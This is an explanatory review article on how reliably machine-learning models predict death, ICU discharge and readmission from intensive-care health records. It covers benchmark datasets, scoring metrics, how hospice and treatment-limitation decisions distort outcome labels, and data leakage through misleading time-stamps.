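# Machine-learning prediction of death, discharge and readmission in intensive care: how reliable it is for clinical use

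## What do these models predict, and how is a prediction made from a hospital record?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients who need organ support, such as a ventilator or dialysis, or constant monitoring. Its patients die more often than those in any other hospital unit. *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2017) puts their death rate at 10% to 29%, depending on age and illness. Intensive care also accounts for roughly 13% to 20% of a hospital's total costs, according to estimates collected in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length of Stay Prediction* (Zepeda-Lugo, Insfran-Rivarola and colleagues, 2026). Beds are scarce, so staff must keep judging who is in danger and who could safely leave.

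Researchers have tried to support those judgements with machine learning. A model here is a formula that a computer fits to data from thousands of past patients whose outcomes are known. It takes a new patient's data and returns a probability. The data come from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of measurements, tests, treatments, notes and codes. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes what the record holds at one Boston hospital: vital signs and infusions charted at the bedside, laboratory results, doctors' orders, drug doses that nurses confirm by scanning the patient's wristband, radiology reports, a discharge summary and billing codes. Staff enter this information to treat patients and to get the hospital paid, not for research.

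### The three tasks

Death is by far the most studied outcome. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, counted 1,307 studies that used open ICU databases up to August 2022. Death was a primary outcome in 67% of them, return to the ICU in 2.7% and length of stay in 2.1%. Some models estimate the risk once, early in the stay, and others update it as new data arrive. The model in *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients* (Lim, Gim and colleagues, 2024), for example, updates its estimate of the risk of death within 24 hours. An early estimate may help clinicians decide how aggressively to treat and what to tell the family, while an updated estimate works more like an alarm that the patient is getting worse.

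The second task is to predict when a patient will leave. A model may predict the remaining stay in hours, or only whether the stay will be long. In the studies that Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues reviewed, the definition of "long" ranged from more than two days to at least fourteen. Managers want these forecasts to plan staffing and to know which beds will come free. A doctor on a ward round instead needs to know whether this patient is ready to go today. Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, built a model to help with this, because staff often recognise late that a patient could leave. *Combining Predictive Models of Mortality and Time-to-Discharge for Improved Outcome Assessment* pairs the risk of death with the chance of discharge in the next 48 hours, so that staff can follow both through the stay.

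The third outcome is ICU readmission, which Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, define as a transfer from the ICU to a general ward and back during the same hospital stay. Clinicians must decide whether to move the patient out now or keep the bed occupied for another day. Moving the patient too early risks readmission or death on the ward, while waiting too long costs money and may keep out someone sicker. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Predictions of Readmission and Mortality for Improved Discharge Decisions*, cite readmission rates of 4% to 14%, with a mean of 7%. Both teams predict a combined outcome of readmission or death within seven days of leaving the ICU. In the three Dutch hospitals that Dam and colleagues studied, between 5.9% and 7.1% of patients had one of these outcomes. In earlier work, Badawi and Breslow (2012),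 in *Readmissions and Death after ICU Discharge*, fitted separate models for readmission and death, using data from more than 400 ICUs.

### One patient's timeline

A hypothetical 71-year-old man with severe pneumonia enters the ICU at 08:00 on a Monday. The hospital runs a mortality model on every patient still in the unit 48 hours after admission.

| Time | Hours since admission | Event | Role in the prediction |
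|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | 0 | He enters the ICU and goes on a ventilator | Observation window opens |
| Wednesday 07:40 | 47.7 | A nurse draws blood | Inside the window, but no result exists yet |
| Wednesday 08:00 | 48 | The model runs | Prediction time: window closes, horizon opens |
| Wednesday 08:25 | 48.4 | The laboratory reports the result | Too late to use |
| Thursday 15:00 | 79 | Doctors and family agree on comfort care; staff withdraw the ventilator | Too late to use |
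| Friday 03:00 | 91 | He dies | Sets the label |
| The following week | – | Coders assign billing codes | Too late to use |

The prediction time is Wednesday at 08:00, and the model can't use any data from after that time. The observation window is the period before the prediction time that supplies the inputs, here the full 48 hours. The prediction horizon is the period after the prediction time in which an outcome counts, here the rest of the hospital stay. The death on Friday falls within it, so the label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, is "died".

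The same patient can have a different label under a different horizon. The patient dies 43 hours after the Wednesday morning prediction, so his label would be "survived" with a 24-hour horizon and "died" with a 48-hour horizon. Some designs also exclude outcomes in the first few hours after the prediction, because a warning ten minutes before a death gives staff no time to act.

For a length-of-stay model, his remaining stay is 43 hours, the same as for a patient who recovers and leaves the unit at the same moment on Friday. Readmission datasets exclude him because he dies in the ICU.

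On Wednesday morning, nobody could have given the model the comfort-care order, because it had not been written yet. In a stored database, later entries sit alongside earlier ones under the same admission number, so the researcher has to cut the record at hour 48. Time-stamps help, but they need care. Johnson and colleagues explain that a bedside entry in their database carries one time for when the measurement applied and another for when staff validated it. In the invented case, a researcher who sorted the blood test by the time of the draw would give the model the result 25 minutes before it existed.

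Billing codes are worse because trained coders assign them after reading the signed notes, and the codes carry no time of day. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita, 2026) leaves diagnosis codes out of its mortality model because there is no way to confirm from the database that a given code was available at hour 48.

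### The standard benchmark and the public databases

The 48-hour set-up in the example is the field's standard test. Harutyunyan and colleagues took the window from a 2012 research competition and built a public benchmark on it. They started with 42,276 adult ICU stays and kept the 21,139 that lasted at least 48 hours and had observations in that time. Models use 17 routine variables to predict whether the patient died before leaving hospital, which happened in 2,797 stays (13.2%). The 48-hour minimum excludes everyone who died or left the unit sooner, which affects the score.

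In a running version of the same benchmark task, the model estimates every hour, from the fourth hour of the stay onwards, whether the patient will die in the next 24 hours. This produces about 3.4 million predictions, and the patient dies within that time in only 2.06% of them. The hospital and the years are the same, so the outcome is about six times rarer only because the question changed.

The data came from MIMIC-III, a de-identified database of more than 60,000 ICU stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers the same hospital from 2008 to 2022. Version 3.1 holds 94,458 ICU stays of 65,366 people (documentation by Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). To protect privacy, the curators shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount. This preserves the intervals within each patient's record, but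 researchers can date a stay only to within about three years.

The eICU Collaborative Research Database, the usual second source, covers 200,859 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, all of them in a telehealth programme run by Philips. AmsterdamUMCdb holds 23,106 admissions of 20,109 patients at a Dutch academic hospital, dating from 2003 to 2016 according to *A guide to sharing open healthcare data*. HiRID, from Bern in Switzerland, has almost 34,000 admissions with an entry every two minutes. Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues (2026) released a Brazilian dataset, *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)*, in May.

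Of the 1,307 studies that Kallout and colleagues counted, 905 used MIMIC-III, 196 used eICU and six used AmsterdamUMCdb. Because MIMIC-III's records come from one hospital in Boston, much of the published research on predicting death in intensive care is based on that hospital's patients.

### How to read the scores

Most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients die, with predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.3, and three survive, with predicted risks of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The patient who died has the higher predicted risk in five of those pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would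 give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk in the example would leave it at 0.83. Calibration is a separate measure of how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens. Among 200 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 would die if the model were well calibrated. If 40 die, the predicted risk is half the actual rate, even if the model ranks patients well. Calibration matters whenever someone reads the output as a probability, for instance in a conversation with a patient's family.

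An alert needs a cut-off, and three more measures describe how well the model performs at that cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Pradhan, Shekhar and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems*, pooled eight studies of death in the ICU and found a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 79.1%. If 130 of 1,000 patients died, about the benchmark's rate, a model with those figures would flag 110 of the 130 and miss 20. It would also flag 182 of the 870 survivors, so 110 of its 292 alerts would be correct, a positive predictive value of 38%.

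A team can instead set the number of alerts. When Uddin and colleagues flagged the 10% of patients at highest predicted risk in their Boston test data, 62% to 67% of those patients died in hospital. The flagged group contained 44% to 50% of all the deaths.

### The older severity scores

Doctors had bedside formulas for predicting death long before they had these models. The Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS), for example, dates from 1984. SAPS and the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) assign points mainly for abnormal vital signs and laboratory values in the first 24 hours of intensive care, then convert the total into a risk of death. Early versions used few inputs so that the score could be calculated by hand. Later versions use more, and APACHE IV needs nearly twice as many variables as APACHE II.

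A European working group published the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) in 1996 to describe how badly each organ is failing, according to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*. It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total between 0 and 24. Although SOFA was not designed to predict death, researchers use it for that with moderate success. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that a 2025 revision, SOFA-2, raised the AUROC for death from 0.77 to 0.79.

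The Stability and Workload Index for Transfer (SWIFT), a discharge score published in 2008, combines where the patient came from, the length of the ICU stay, two blood-gas measures and a coma score. Heo and colleagues cite tests by other groups in which its AUROC was 0.51 and 0.58, hardly better than chance, but it reached 0.69 and 0.68 on their own two datasets.

Any new model should at least outperform these formulas, and most do. Across the prediction studies that Kallout and colleagues reviewed, the median AUROC was 0.84 for the new models and 0.73 for the older scores. The comparison slightly favors the new models, since a model that uses 48 hours of data has a day more information than a score computed after 24 hours.

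### The common model types

Logistic regression is the simplest and still the most common. It multiplies each input by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights. The formula takes a fixed-length list of numbers, but a patient's record is an irregular series of measurements, so researchers summarise it. Harutyunyan and colleagues took 17 variables, cut each series into seven overlapping stretches and computed six statistics for each stretch, such as the minimum and the mean. This gave 714 inputs per patient.

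Gradient boosting starts from similar summaries but builds a long sequence of small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones. It can learn thresholds and combinations that nobody specified, for example that a normal blood pressure means something different in a patient on drugs that raise it.

Neural networks can work directly on the series of measurements. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the stay step by step and updates a running summary. Patients often have no new value for a given hour, so the benchmark filled each gap with the last known value and added a marker showing whether the value was measured in that hour.

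Pretrained models treat a record as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Researchers first train the model on general tasks whose answers are already in the record, such as predicting the next measurement, and then adapt it to one outcome. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multi-task Learning and Multi-task Pre-training* (2020) is an early test of pretraining on hospital time series. Its training set had 17,500 MIMIC-III patients, and its tasks included predicting imminent death and 30-day readmission.

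Among the prediction studies in Kallout and colleagues' review, just under half used linear or logistic regression, 40% used neural networks and 29% used boosting, and many tried several. The type of model seems to matter much less than how carefully the inputs are prepared. When Uddin and colleagues compared three types on patients from 2020 to 2022, gradient boosting had an AUROC 0.007 higher than the neural network, which in turn was 0.010 higher than logistic regression. In an earlier version of their study, a logistic regression that lumped together statistics from different variables had reached an AUROC of only 0.769, while a properly constructed one reached 0.887 on the later patients.

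### Present scores

The AUROC for predicting death is usually between 0.83 and 0.97, the range across the ten studies Pradhan and colleagues reviewed. Results between 0.85 and 0.90 are typical of large datasets. A model that runs at admission reached 0.856 in *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission*. One that makes a daily estimate of the risk of death in the next 48 hours reached 0.886 in *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, compared with 0.719 for SOFA on the same patients. There is some reason to doubt the highest figures. Lim and colleagues report 0.964 at their own hospital in Seoul, after excluding patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, but 0.87 to 0.89 on data from elsewhere.

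Models can distinguish short stays from long ones well, but predicting the actual duration is much harder. Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues pooled ten studies and obtained a discrimination score of 0.90, with single studies ranging from 0.72 to 0.98. Most of the studies they reviewed predicted only whether a stay would be short or long. In the MIMIC-III benchmark, the best model that estimated the remaining stay directly was wrong by 94 hours on average, nearly four days.

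Models predict readmission less well than death or discharge. Dam and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77 when they tested each Dutch hospital's model on that hospital's own patients. Heo and colleagues reached 0.80 on MIMIC-IV and 0.76 at a Korean hospital. Studies that predict several outcomes from the same records also find readmission harder to predict than death. In *Explainable time-series deep learning models for the prediction of mortality*, networks trained on MIMIC-IV did better on death than on prolonged stay or readmission. In *Utilizing machine learning models for predicting outcomes in acute pancreatitis*, which studied ICU patients, several models exceeded 0.90 for death in hospital, but none reached 0.70 for readmission within 30 days of discharge.

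Given two patients, one who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, a model with an AUROC of 0.90 ranks them in the wrong order one time in ten, and a model with an AUROC of 0.75 does so one time in four. Part of the difference in AUROC between mortality and readmission models is probably due to which patients they rank. A mortality model ranks everyone in the unit, from patients recovering after routine surgery to patients in multiple organ failure. A readmission model ranks only patients whom a doctor has judged well enough to leave, which excludes most of the easy cases.

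## Do the recorded outcomes measure what the model is meant to predict?

A model can have a high AUROC even if its label doesn't measure what clinicians want to know. The three labels come from administrative records of when a patient dies, leaves the unit or returns to it. The timing of these events depends on the patient's illness, but also on staff decisions, whether beds are free and, in the United States, how hospitals use hospice care.

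### Which deaths count

A mortality model can predict death in the ICU, death before leaving hospital, or death within a fixed period such as 30 days. Death rates can differ greatly between these outcomes. Of the 299 patients in *Long-term outcome in medical patients aged 80 or over*, 46% died in the ICU, 55% died before leaving hospital and 72% died within a year of admission.

The standard benchmark uses death in hospital as its outcome, and newer work on MIMIC-IV such as *LLM4EHR* (2026) keeps that definition. *LLM4EHR* includes only the first ICU stay of each hospital admission, because one death could otherwise label several ICU stays. In-hospital death also has no fixed time horizon. A patient who recovers, moves to a ward and dies there five weeks later of a new infection is labelled "died", while a patient who goes home and dies the next day is labelled "survived".

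Death in the ICU is closer to the time of the prediction, but databases record it in different ways. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) had to build the label separately for each of four databases. In the Amsterdam data, the study identified deaths by the destination "Overleden" (Dutch for "passed away") and used the time of leaving the unit as the time of death. In the Bern data, it used a status field and the time of the last heart rate or blood pressure reading. MIMIC-IV has a single flag for death in the ICU or elsewhere in the hospital, so the study checked whether the patient's last ward was an ICU. For a model that predicts death within 24 hours, a difference of a few hours between these substitute times of death can change the label.

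A 30-day label counts deaths within 30 days wherever they happen. Law, Bosch and colleagues (2024), in *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality*, followed 2.55 million Medicare patients aged 66 or over who entered an ICU with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They found that 26.9% died in the hospital that admitted them and 38.8% died within 30 days. A third of the 30-day deaths happened outside that hospital, half of them in hospice. About 25,000 other patients died in hospital after day 30. The in-hospital and 30-day labels therefore disagree for about 14% of patients, and more than one in six of the patients recorded as hospital survivors were dead by day 30. That proportion would probably be lower among younger patients or those with less deadly conditions.

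Hospitals often prefer the in-hospital mortality label because they don't have to follow anyone after discharge. A 30-day label requires linking patients to outside death records, and a patient who dies but isn't linked is wrongly counted as a survivor. *Short-term mortality after intensive care admission*, which uses MIMIC-IV, counts patients with no recorded date of death as alive. To show how much this could matter, the paper recalculates one-year mortality on the extreme assumption that every hospital survivor without a recorded date of death had died.

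### Hospice transfers

Hospice care aims to keep dying patients comfortable rather than cure them. American hospitals discharge patients to hospice at home or in a separate facility. Schorr, Angelo and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Association of Increasing Hospice Use With Decreasing Hospital Mortality* that a patient can also receive hospice care inside the discharging hospital and still count as a hospital survivor. A model trained to predict in-hospital death is then given a dying patient as an example of survival.

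In-hospital mortality counts patients discharged to hospice as survivors. Cummins, Gerber and colleagues (2025), in *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke*, list this as a limitation of their own model, since patients on comfort care had probably gone to hospice. Figures from Nyambod, Wagoh and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units*, suggest how large the problem is. Of 878 patients in the eICU database whose doctors ordered comfort care alone within a day of admission, 227 (26%) left hospital alive. A few may have recovered, but most more likely went to hospice.

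These errors matter more because they don't fall on patients at random. Schorr and colleagues found that hospice patients were older and had more chronic illnesses than patients who died in hospital. Hospice was also more common in non-teaching hospitals, in the South and among white patients. A model trained where hospice use is high could therefore underestimate the risk of death for old patients with several chronic illnesses, who are among those most likely to die.

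Law and colleagues show that discharges to hospice can distort comparisons of hospitals by in-hospital deaths. Safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and underinsured patients, sent fewer people to hospice than other hospitals did. After adjustment for illness and other differences, their patients had 9% higher odds of dying in hospital than patients elsewhere, but about the same odds of dying within 30 days. Of the 666 safety-net hospitals, 174 were rated poor performers when ranked by in-hospital deaths, and 88 of those were no longer rated poor performers when ranked by 30-day deaths.

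Hospitals can reduce their recorded deaths by moving more patients to hospice, and they have an incentive to do so. New York Presbyterian – Brooklyn Methodist Hospital (2025) had 16% more deaths in 2021 than expected from its patients' recorded illnesses. Its taskforce set out to move more patients to hospice and to improve documentation, which raises the number of expected deaths. Both changes may be good for patients, but they also alter the data on which someone may later train a model. According to *Association of hospice utilization and publicly reported outcomes*, the US Medicare agency worried that leaving all hospice patients out of its published 30-day death rates would encourage hospitals to enrol high-risk patients in hospice too early. From 2008 it therefore left out only those already in hospice by the first hospital day.

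### Deaths that follow a decision

Many ICU patients die after doctors, usually with the family, decide to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment. These decisions, called treatment limitations, include do-not-resuscitate orders and comfort care. *End-of-Life Practices in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a European study of 37 units in 17 countries, in which 76% of dying patients had some limitation. *Limitation of life-sustaining therapies in critically ill patients with COVID-19* reports limitations for 42% of patients who died within 90 days. *Practice and Predictors of Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders in a Tertiary-Care Intensive Care Unit* reports that 55% of patients who died in a Saudi ICU had a do-not-resuscitate order.

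The decision to withdraw treatment also affects when the patient dies. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* reports a median of 21.5 minutes from withdrawal to cardiac arrest in 44 patients. The invented patient with pneumonia died 43 hours after the model ran, twelve hours after staff withdrew his ventilator on Thursday afternoon. If his family had met the doctors a day earlier, he might have died 19 hours after the prediction. His label for a 24-hour prediction would then be "died" instead of "survived", although every measurement up to the prediction time would be the same.

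End-of-life practice varies widely between places. In the European study, doctors withdrew treatment in 5% of the recorded cases in one country and 69% in another. In *Variations in end-of-life practices in intensive care units worldwide (Ethicus-2)*, Avidan, Sprung and Schefold found that failed resuscitation accounted for 3.7% of cases in Northern Europe and 65.4% in Africa. Nyambod and colleagues compared American units after balancing their patients on twelve characteristics, including age and severity of illness. Treatment limitations were documented in 16.5% of admissions in the fifth of units that limited treatment most often, and in 5.7% in the fifth that limited it least often. In Singapore, *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* links these decisions to race, religion and hospital paying class as well as to illness. A model trained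 on the resulting deaths may also learn some of these patterns.

Older scores differ in whether they take such decisions into account. The 2007 version of the Mortality Probability Admission Model includes a patient's resuscitation status at admission, but APACHE IVa, a version of the severity score introduced earlier, has no input for treatment limitations. Nyambod and colleagues tested APACHE IVa on 136,236 admissions:

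| Treatment documented in the first 24 hours | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | 10.5% | 6.5% | 0.62 |
| Limits on resuscitation | 22.3% | 26.1% | 1.17 |
| Comfort care only | 39.6% | 74.1% | 1.87 |

Adding the treatment decision to the score raised its AUROC from 0.866 to 0.876. The gap in the table doesn't prove that the decisions caused the extra deaths, because doctors may limit treatment after noticing something that the score misses. Nyambod and colleagues warn against inferring causation for that reason.

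One response is to exclude the affected patients. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) repeated its analysis without patients on comfort care, which removed 973 people from its MIMIC-III data and 2,593 from eICU. The AUROC of its largest model fell only from 0.858 to 0.848 in MIMIC-III and from 0.864 to 0.860 in eICU. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, fell further in MIMIC-III, from 0.443 to 0.362. Some of that drop occurred because deaths are rarer once these patients are removed. Calibration also worsened for the older score SAPS II, which had predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred in MIMIC-III and predicted 2.7 times as many without the comfort-care patients.

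These patients therefore seem to have little effect on the ranking but more on the predicted probabilities. The exclusion is also hard to apply at the bedside, because clinicians don't know which patients will later move to comfort care.

*Learning Tasks for Multitask Learning* (2018) instead counts a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care note as a death, because a warning may be of little use once staff have decided to hold back treatment. But survival among patients with such orders can differ widely. In the Saudi unit, 82% of patients with a do-not-resuscitate order died in hospital, whereas in Nyambod and colleagues' American data, 74% of patients with an early limit on resuscitation left hospital alive. Some of that difference comes from timing, since the American figures include only orders from the first 24 hours. Even so, the patients labelled as deaths because of an order would mostly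 be real deaths in the Saudi unit but mostly survivors in the American data.

Many databases don't allow either correction. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, could not separate deaths after treatment withdrawal from other deaths, because MIMIC-IV and eICU do not record withdrawal decisions consistently. The distinction matters a great deal for their patients, who had brain injuries and other severe neurological illnesses. In the Danish neurological unit in *Treatment‐Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care*, doctors withdrew treatment from 17.9% of patients and withheld it from another 7.2%. Cheng and colleagues accept that their model may have learned past habits of limiting treatment, which would be dangerous if doctors used its output to decide whether to continue treatment.

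A doctor who asks about a patient's risk often wants to know whether the patient would survive with full treatment. No database records this for patients whose ventilation was withdrawn.

### Ready to leave, or gone?

A recovering patient becomes well enough for a ward, a doctor decides on the transfer, and some time later staff move the patient. Length-of-stay labels use the time of the move.

Suppose a woman is well enough to leave intensive care at 06:00 on Saturday. Her doctors agree to the transfer at 10:00, but the ward has no free bed until Sunday, and she leaves at 16:00 that day, 34 hours after she was ready. If a model predicts at 10:00 on Saturday whether she will leave within 24 hours, the label is "no". A patient with identical measurements would be labelled "yes" on a day when the ward had space.

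Without data on free beds, no model can tell these two patients apart, so it will give both a probability somewhere in between, which depends on how often the ward was full during the training years. If the inputs include the hour and the day of the week, the model can also learn the unit's transfer routine, such as a habit of moving patients after the morning round. These predictions are useful to a bed manager, who needs to know when the bed will come free, but they could mislead a doctor, because a low chance of departure may mean that the patient is still ill or only that ward beds were usually scarce. If the hospital opens more ward beds, the model will keep predicting the old delays until someone retrains it.

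When the ICU is full, doctors may also move a patient out sooner than they would like, and the recorded discharge is then weak evidence that the patient has recovered.

A better label requires a record of when a patient was ready to leave, separate from when the patient left. MIMIC-III has a discharge-planning table with both the time staff cleared a patient to leave the unit and the time of departure. With both times, a team can predict clearance and measure the delay separately. Clearance is still a doctor's judgement, so a model trained on it learns to predict when doctors at that hospital consider a patient ready, including any excess caution.

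Patients also leave intensive care for reasons other than recovery. *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (2024) labels each stay as death or survival and equates survival with "successful discharge", so a transfer to hospice would count as a success. Length of stay has a similar problem. In Nyambod and colleagues' data, the median ICU stay was 43.2 hours for patients on full treatment and 18.2 hours for those on comfort care. A "short stay" label therefore groups patients who recovered quickly with patients who were dying.

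A team can keep early deaths apart from early discharges by predicting death and length of stay together, with a single model that assigns patients to one of several outcome classes. *Concurrent prediction of in-hospital mortality and length of stay* (Wei, Gay and colleagues, 2025) compared a model of this kind with separate models for the two outcomes, using hospital records from Oxfordshire.

### What counts as a readmission

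Definitions vary even more for readmission. In *Deep learning models for ICU readmission prediction*, Koumantakis, Remoundou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 24 studies and found that both the definition and the time frame differed considerably. The mean AUROC across the eleven studies they could pool was 0.78, but this average is a poor guide to how any one model will perform because the tasks were so different. Heterogeneity was 99.9%, meaning that almost all the variation between the results came from differences between the studies rather than chance.

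A short readmission window, such as 48 or 72 hours, best reflects the discharge decision, since a patient who returns the next day may well have left too early. But it captures few events. Heo and colleagues cite unplanned return rates of 1.9% within 24 hours and 4.5% within 72 hours, while 8.6% of patients return at some point during the same hospital stay. A longer window gives the model more examples, but a return on day 20 may be unrelated to the original discharge. Heo and colleagues chose seven days because an earlier meta-analysis had used it as a benchmark.

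Some returns to the ICU are planned, for instance when a surgeon operates in two stages, so they do not show whether the discharge was safe. Heo and colleagues joined such stays into one continuous stay and counted only emergency returns. Readmissions within a 30-day window can also be missed, because many patients have left hospital by then and may fall ill somewhere else. If the database covers only one hospital, a patient who enters another hospital's ICU looks the same as one who stays well.

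An invented example shows how much these choices matter. In it, 1,000 patients leave one ICU alive for a ward, and all returns to the ICU in the first seven days happen during the same hospital stay.

| Outcome | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned return within 48 hours | 20 | 2.0% |
| Unplanned return within 72 hours | 30 | 3.0% |
| Unplanned return within 7 days | 50 | 5.0% |
| Any return within 7 days, including 10 planned ones | 60 | 6.0% |
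| Unplanned return or death on the ward within 7 days | 65 | 6.5% |
| Unplanned return during the same hospital stay | 65 | 6.5% |
| Unplanned return within 30 days, this hospital only | 80 | 8.0% |
| Unplanned return within 30 days, all hospitals | 90 | 9.0% |

The rate for the same patients ranges from 2% to 9%, depending on how the outcome is defined. Two of the definitions give 6.5%, but only 50 patients meet both. One also counts 15 patients who died on the ward, and the other also counts 15 who returned after the first week.

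### When death prevents a return

A patient who dies on the ward can no longer return to the ICU, so statisticians call death a competing event for readmission. Suppose 100 patients leave the unit, 20 die on the ward on the first day, and 20 of the remaining 80 return on the second. The true readmission rate is 20%. A survival analysis that treats the patients who died as lost to follow-up gives 20/80, or 25%, as if they would have returned at the same rate as the survivors.

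A yes-or-no label for readmission gives the correct readmission rate of 20%, but it groups the 20 patients who died with the 60 who recovered, because neither group was readmitted. The model then learns to give low scores to patients who resemble those who died. A doctor who reads a low score as a sign that discharge is safe could make a serious mistake.

Ward deaths without a return to intensive care are common. *Use of post-unit hospital deaths of ICU survivors as a quality indicator* reviews 796 British ICU admissions. The records listed 60 patients as having died in hospital after leaving the unit. Only two of the 60 had returned to intensive care and died there. Ten had unexpected complications, but staff considered readmission inappropriate for seven of these ten. The recorded outcome was wrong for seven of the 60, who had left hospital alive.

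This is why Heo and colleagues, like Dam and colleagues before them, predict a combined outcome of readmission or death. The combined outcome also makes hospitals easier to compare. Suppose 100 patients get worse on the ward at each of two hospitals. The first hospital readmits 80 to intensive care and 20 die on the ward, while the second readmits 40 and 60 die. The second has half as many readmissions, but both have 100 events under the combined outcome.

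Some of the deaths counted in the combined outcome are expected. In the British review, nine patients had left the ICU with treatment limits in place, and 16 had learned during their ICU stay that they had end-stage disease. For many of them, moving to the ward may have been the right decision, yet the combined label counts it as a failed discharge. The change of label also affects comparisons with older scores. Heo and colleagues suggest that SWIFT did worse on their data than in its original study partly because it was designed to predict readmission alone. In 2012, Badawi and Breslow instead fitted separate models for readmission and death, but this approach gives the doctor two numbers to weigh. Every version of the label exists only for patients whom a doctor chose to discharge.

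### The same label in different years

What a recorded outcome measures can change over time even if its definition stays the same. Schorr and colleagues studied 10.5 million American hospital patients with six common diagnoses and found that hospice use rose between 2007 and 2011 while recorded hospital mortality fell. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore reflect a change in where patients died. European ICUs also limited treatment more often in 2015–2016 than in 1999–2000, so deaths in old and recent training sets follow different treatment decisions. Researchers can date a stay in MIMIC-IV only to within about three years, which makes it difficult to match such a shift to a particular policy change.

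Coding systems also change. MIMIC-IV contains newer diagnosis codes than MIMIC-III, so *LLM4EHR* had to use a revised mapping to reconstruct the older benchmark's 25 disease labels, which kept their names but were built from different codes. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that hospitals generally document data more carefully when they also use them for national quality reports. A new reporting requirement can therefore change the records even when the patients have not changed.

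Changes in how outcomes are recorded may affect only a few hospitals. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* uses a Polish registry of ICU stays from 2010 to 2020, in which 921 records (3.6%) carry an outcome code whose meaning the registry's custodian could not confirm. The researchers classified these patients as survivors because the other fields suggested they had survived. All 921 records came from two centres between 2016 and 2019, so if a model were trained on data from before 2016 and tested on later data, the unexplained code would appear only in the test data.

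## How does later information get into the model's inputs?

The labels for death, discharge and readmission come from the end of a patient's stay or later. Other entries from that period can end up in the model's inputs if researchers don't remove them. The model then learns from information it won't have at the bedside, which is called leakage, and its score on stored data is too high. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* likens leakage to a clinical trial in which someone accidentally reveals who received the drug.

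A leak can come from a field with no medical content. In an example from the same paper, a team collects most patients with a disease from one source and most patients without it from another, then numbers them source by source. A model can then tell the two groups apart by patient number alone. In hospital records, leaks usually come from entries whose times are missing or misleading.

### What exists at hour 48

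The model runs for the invented patient with pneumonia at 08:00 on Wednesday, 48 hours after he enters the ICU. The table shows eight entries from his record as a researcher might find them in the database years later.

| Entry in the database | Time attached to it | When it reached the system | What the model could use on Wednesday at 08:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate from the monitor | Wednesday 07:55 | Wednesday 07:56 | The stored value |
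| Blood culture, with the species of bacteria | Monday 09:00 | Growth reported Tuesday 21:00, species Wednesday 14:00 | Only that bacteria were growing |
| Body weight, 71 kg | Monday 08:30 | Typed as 17 kg on Monday, corrected Wednesday 11:00 | Only the wrong value |
| Nurse's skin check | Wednesday 07:10 | Wednesday 09:05 | Nothing |
| Blood test | Wednesday 07:40 | Wednesday 08:25 | Nothing |
| Billing code for inserting a catheter | Monday 10:00 | The following week | Nothing |
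| Total ICU stay, 91 hours | None | Friday 03:00 | Nothing |
| Diagnosis codes | None | The following week | Nothing |

A researcher who kept every row dated before Wednesday at 08:00 would keep the first six. Of those, only the heart rate matches what the model could have used at the time.

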